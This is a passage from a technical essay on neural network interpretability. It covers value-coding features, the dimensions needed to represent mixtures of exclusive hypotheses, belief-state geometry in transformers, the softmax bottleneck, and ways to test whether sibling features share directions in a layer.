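### Features that record a presence or a value

Circles can also form among items with no pattern of co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether a discrete property holds, such as whether a token is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can recover, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle.

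One network was trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Another was trained to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once across the training and test data, so the inputs contained no useful co-occurrence pattern. The networks' representations of the numbers still formed circles, and those of the cities formed a map. A linear probe could locate cities left out of its training with an R² of 0.98.

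The networks used these values in their calculations. Keeping only the directions that carried them lowered the map network's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the addition network's from 100% to 94%. Removing only those directions lowered accuracy to 22% and 3%, respectively.

The cities are mutually exclusive because each position in the pair holds only one city, and two coordinates are enough to distinguish all 1,000. But the network learned those coordinates because its task required comparing locations. To decide between the two explanations for a pattern in a trained model, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the pattern follows the features' co-occurrence.

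### Why uncertainty takes almost as many dimensions as there are siblings

Siblings can also share a vector when the model has not settled on one of them. If a description fits several breeds, the model may need a probability for each. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities of n mutually exclusive hypotheses, which add up to 1. If hypothesis i has direction wᵢ, a linear representation of the mixture is

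h = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

To represent every mixture of n exclusive hypotheses in this way, a layer needs n − 1 dimensions.

1. Suppose the layer has fewer dimensions. Then there are numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, for which both Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ = 0.
2. Start with equal probabilities and add a small multiple of cᵢ to each pᵢ. The probabilities still add up to 1 and remain positive, but the mixture has changed.
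3. The activation vector has not changed, so no decoder can distinguish the two mixtures.

If four breeds are stored as two antipodal pairs in a plane, an even split between the breeds in either pair produces the zero vector, so the two splits can't be distinguished. Arranging n breeds as a simplex avoids this with n − 1 dimensions, which is the minimum. A curved encoding also needs at least n − 1 dimensions if it is continuous, by a theorem in topology called invariance of domain.

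If a layer must represent arbitrary mixtures of siblings, exclusivity saves only one dimension. Twenty-four dimensions can hold 196,560 binary siblings at least 60 degrees apart when the model is certain which one applies, but only 25 siblings when it can assign them any probabilities.

A model rarely needs every mixture, though. If at most s siblings ever have a positive probability at the same time, 2s dimensions are enough for any n. Give each sibling a different angle θᵢ and the direction

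wᵢ = (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, cos 2θᵢ, sin 2θᵢ, …, cos sθᵢ, sin sθᵢ)

For s = 1, this is the polygon of binary siblings. For larger s and any set S of s candidates, the product of 1 − cos(θ − θⱼ) over all j in S is zero at the candidates' angles and positive at every other sibling's. It expands to a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a linear readout of h gives its average over the mixture. That average is zero only if all the probability lies on S, so any other mixture with the same vector can use only candidates in S. Different mixtures of the same candidates also give different vectors, as they do for any fixed set of up to 2s + 1 points on this curve.

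As in the polygon, the margins become tiny for large n, so a practical layer needs more width. A sibling group whose probability is divided among s candidates behaves roughly like s active features, and the required width grows with s, as in sparse recovery.

### Belief states in transformers

Researchers have used hidden Markov models to test whether transformers hold such mixtures. A hidden Markov model is always in exactly one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and may change state. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

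Let η be the current belief state, and let the table T⁽ˣ⁾ give the probability of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. After the observer sees x, the new belief state is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. For three hidden states, all possible beliefs lie in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on tokens from a process with three hidden states. The correct belief about the current state, given the tokens so far, assigns a probability to each of the three states and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Together, these points form a fractal. Linear regression found a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space where the activations formed the same fractal. The plane has n −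 1 = 2 dimensions, the number needed to represent every mixture of n = 3 states. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed nearly all the points at the centre of the triangle.

In another process, the beliefs varied in four dimensions, but some of them led to the same next-token prediction. The researchers could recover the full geometry from all layers combined, but not from the final layer. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions. A model can therefore keep a mixture in its inner layers and discard part of it before the output.

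Later work tested several sibling groups at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. The state of each process varied in two dimensions. A joint representation of all 243 combinations would need 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five processes need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A network wide enough for the joint representation gave similar results.

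The large reduction comes from independence between groups. Within a group, three exclusive states still take two dimensions, so exclusivity saves only one dimension per group, which is also the limit for linear decoders. Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about different processes depend on one another. The networks still used about ten dimensions at first, and with enough noise they later used more to recover the lost information. *Beliefs in feedback*, a 2026 paper on processes that influence each other, proves that separate beliefs can remain sufficient when two interacting agents start out uncorrelated.

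Large language models can also form these beliefs about processes they first see in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the belief in a model's later layers with a different one moved its predictions towards those implied by the new belief.

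High probe scores should be interpreted cautiously, because a regression can use many features of an activation vector to predict a few probabilities. Balcells and colleagues found fairly high scores for most process types even on sequences without the relevant long-range structure. However, for two of the four types, the activations predicted beliefs better than the correct next-token probabilities could, which suggests that the models kept information beyond their next-token prediction. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also recovered belief states from a pretrained model, but the simplex was visibly noisy even when R² was high.

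The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. Beliefs about which of Jerpelea's eight planted states is current vary in seven dimensions. A linear probe recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the true state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made. For a network trained on text in which the state could jump anywhere, instead of only to a neighbour, the R² was 0.41. Much of the result therefore reflects evidence about the current state, and a smaller part depends on knowing how states follow one another.

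In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without choosing the hypotheses in advance. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder latents and found 13 candidate simplices, most with three corners. A simplex can appear even when each latent merely covers its own part of the space, so Levinson tested whether position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single latent. Five candidates passed on at least one set of samples, and none of three random groups did. Only one of the five also scored higher than the random groups when Levinson steered the model towards a corner. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, but one corner was hard to identify in text.

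In these experiments, each group had far fewer states than the layer had dimensions, so a full simplex fitted easily. The experiments show that transformers can represent mixtures, but not what happens when the mixtures don't fit, as in the output layer of a language model.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The score of token v is w_v·h, where h is the final activation vector. For any two tokens u and v,

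log(P(u)/P(v)) = (w_u − w_v)·h

A distribution over n tokens has n − 1 independent probability ratios, so a model needs at least n − 1 dimensions to express every distribution. The same limit applies to linear mixtures of exclusive hypotheses. The rank of a table is the number of linearly independent rows it has. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the table of true log probabilities across contexts has a rank more than one above the model's width, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

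For example, suppose the token vectors exactly satisfied king − man = queen − woman. Then after every text

P(king) × P(woman) = P(queen) × P(man)

The model could never make "king" and "woman" both likely while making "queen" and "man" both unlikely. Each additional relation of this kind rules out more distributions.

How much this matters depends on which distributions a model needs to predict text. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that restricting the output layer's rank to below about 1,000 made predictions noticeably worse, regardless of the model's size. That rank is far higher than the few dimensions needed to identify a token, but far lower than a vocabulary of tens of thousands would need for arbitrary mixtures.

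Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the bottleneck more directly. For about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models, Izzo counted how often each token came next. Scores limited to 2,560 dimensions, with no other constraint, matched these distributions much more closely than even the largest Pythia model did. This limit explains little of the models' error on this sample. Izzo warns that training involves about 300 billion predictions, and it is unclear whether 2,560 dimensions would be enough for a much larger sample.

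*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the narrow output layer also distorts the training signal passed back to the rest of the network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats that layer as a practical limit on what models can express. Izzo's result concerns only whether suitable vectors exist, so training could still fail to find them.

### Deciding whether siblings are exclusive in a layer

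For capacity, siblings count as exclusive in a layer if later layers never need information about two of them from the same activation vector. How often they occur together in the text gives a first estimate, but this has to be counted over the right span, which is one position for the identity of the current token and may be hundreds of tokens for the topics of a passage. An antipodal pair works only if the rarer sibling occurs without the other more than half the time. Tighter packings require much rarer co-occurrence because two siblings that occur together can be mistaken for a third.

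Researchers could next check whether the layer carries earlier siblings forward by comparing texts where "poodle" follows "beagle" with texts where "poodle" appears alone. If a probe at "poodle" can still detect the beagle, and removing that information changes the model's later predictions, the vector at "poodle" has to hold both siblings. If removing it there has no effect, later layers may be getting the information from the vector at "beagle", since a transformer can attend to earlier positions.

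Researchers could test for mixtures using texts that don't specify the breed. For example, a description might have a known 70% probability of referring to a beagle and a 30% probability of referring to a basset hound. They could vary these probabilities, check whether the activation vector changes to match, and edit the vector to see whether the model's predictions change accordingly. Levinson's comparison with the best single latent would help distinguish a mixture from several separate detectors.

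The number of siblings that share the probability also matters. If the model can divide it freely among n siblings, the vectors should vary in about n − 1 dimensions, so exclusivity saves almost no dimensions. If only two or three siblings are ever plausible together, far fewer dimensions may be enough. A decoder that only has to identify the most likely breed can ignore the other probabilities, but predicting the next word may require them.

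Whether siblings occur together can differ between layers of the same model. Tokens in the vocabulary are mutually exclusive, and at the input the current token is known, so only one applies. At the output, still only one token can come next, but the model must divide its probability among many.
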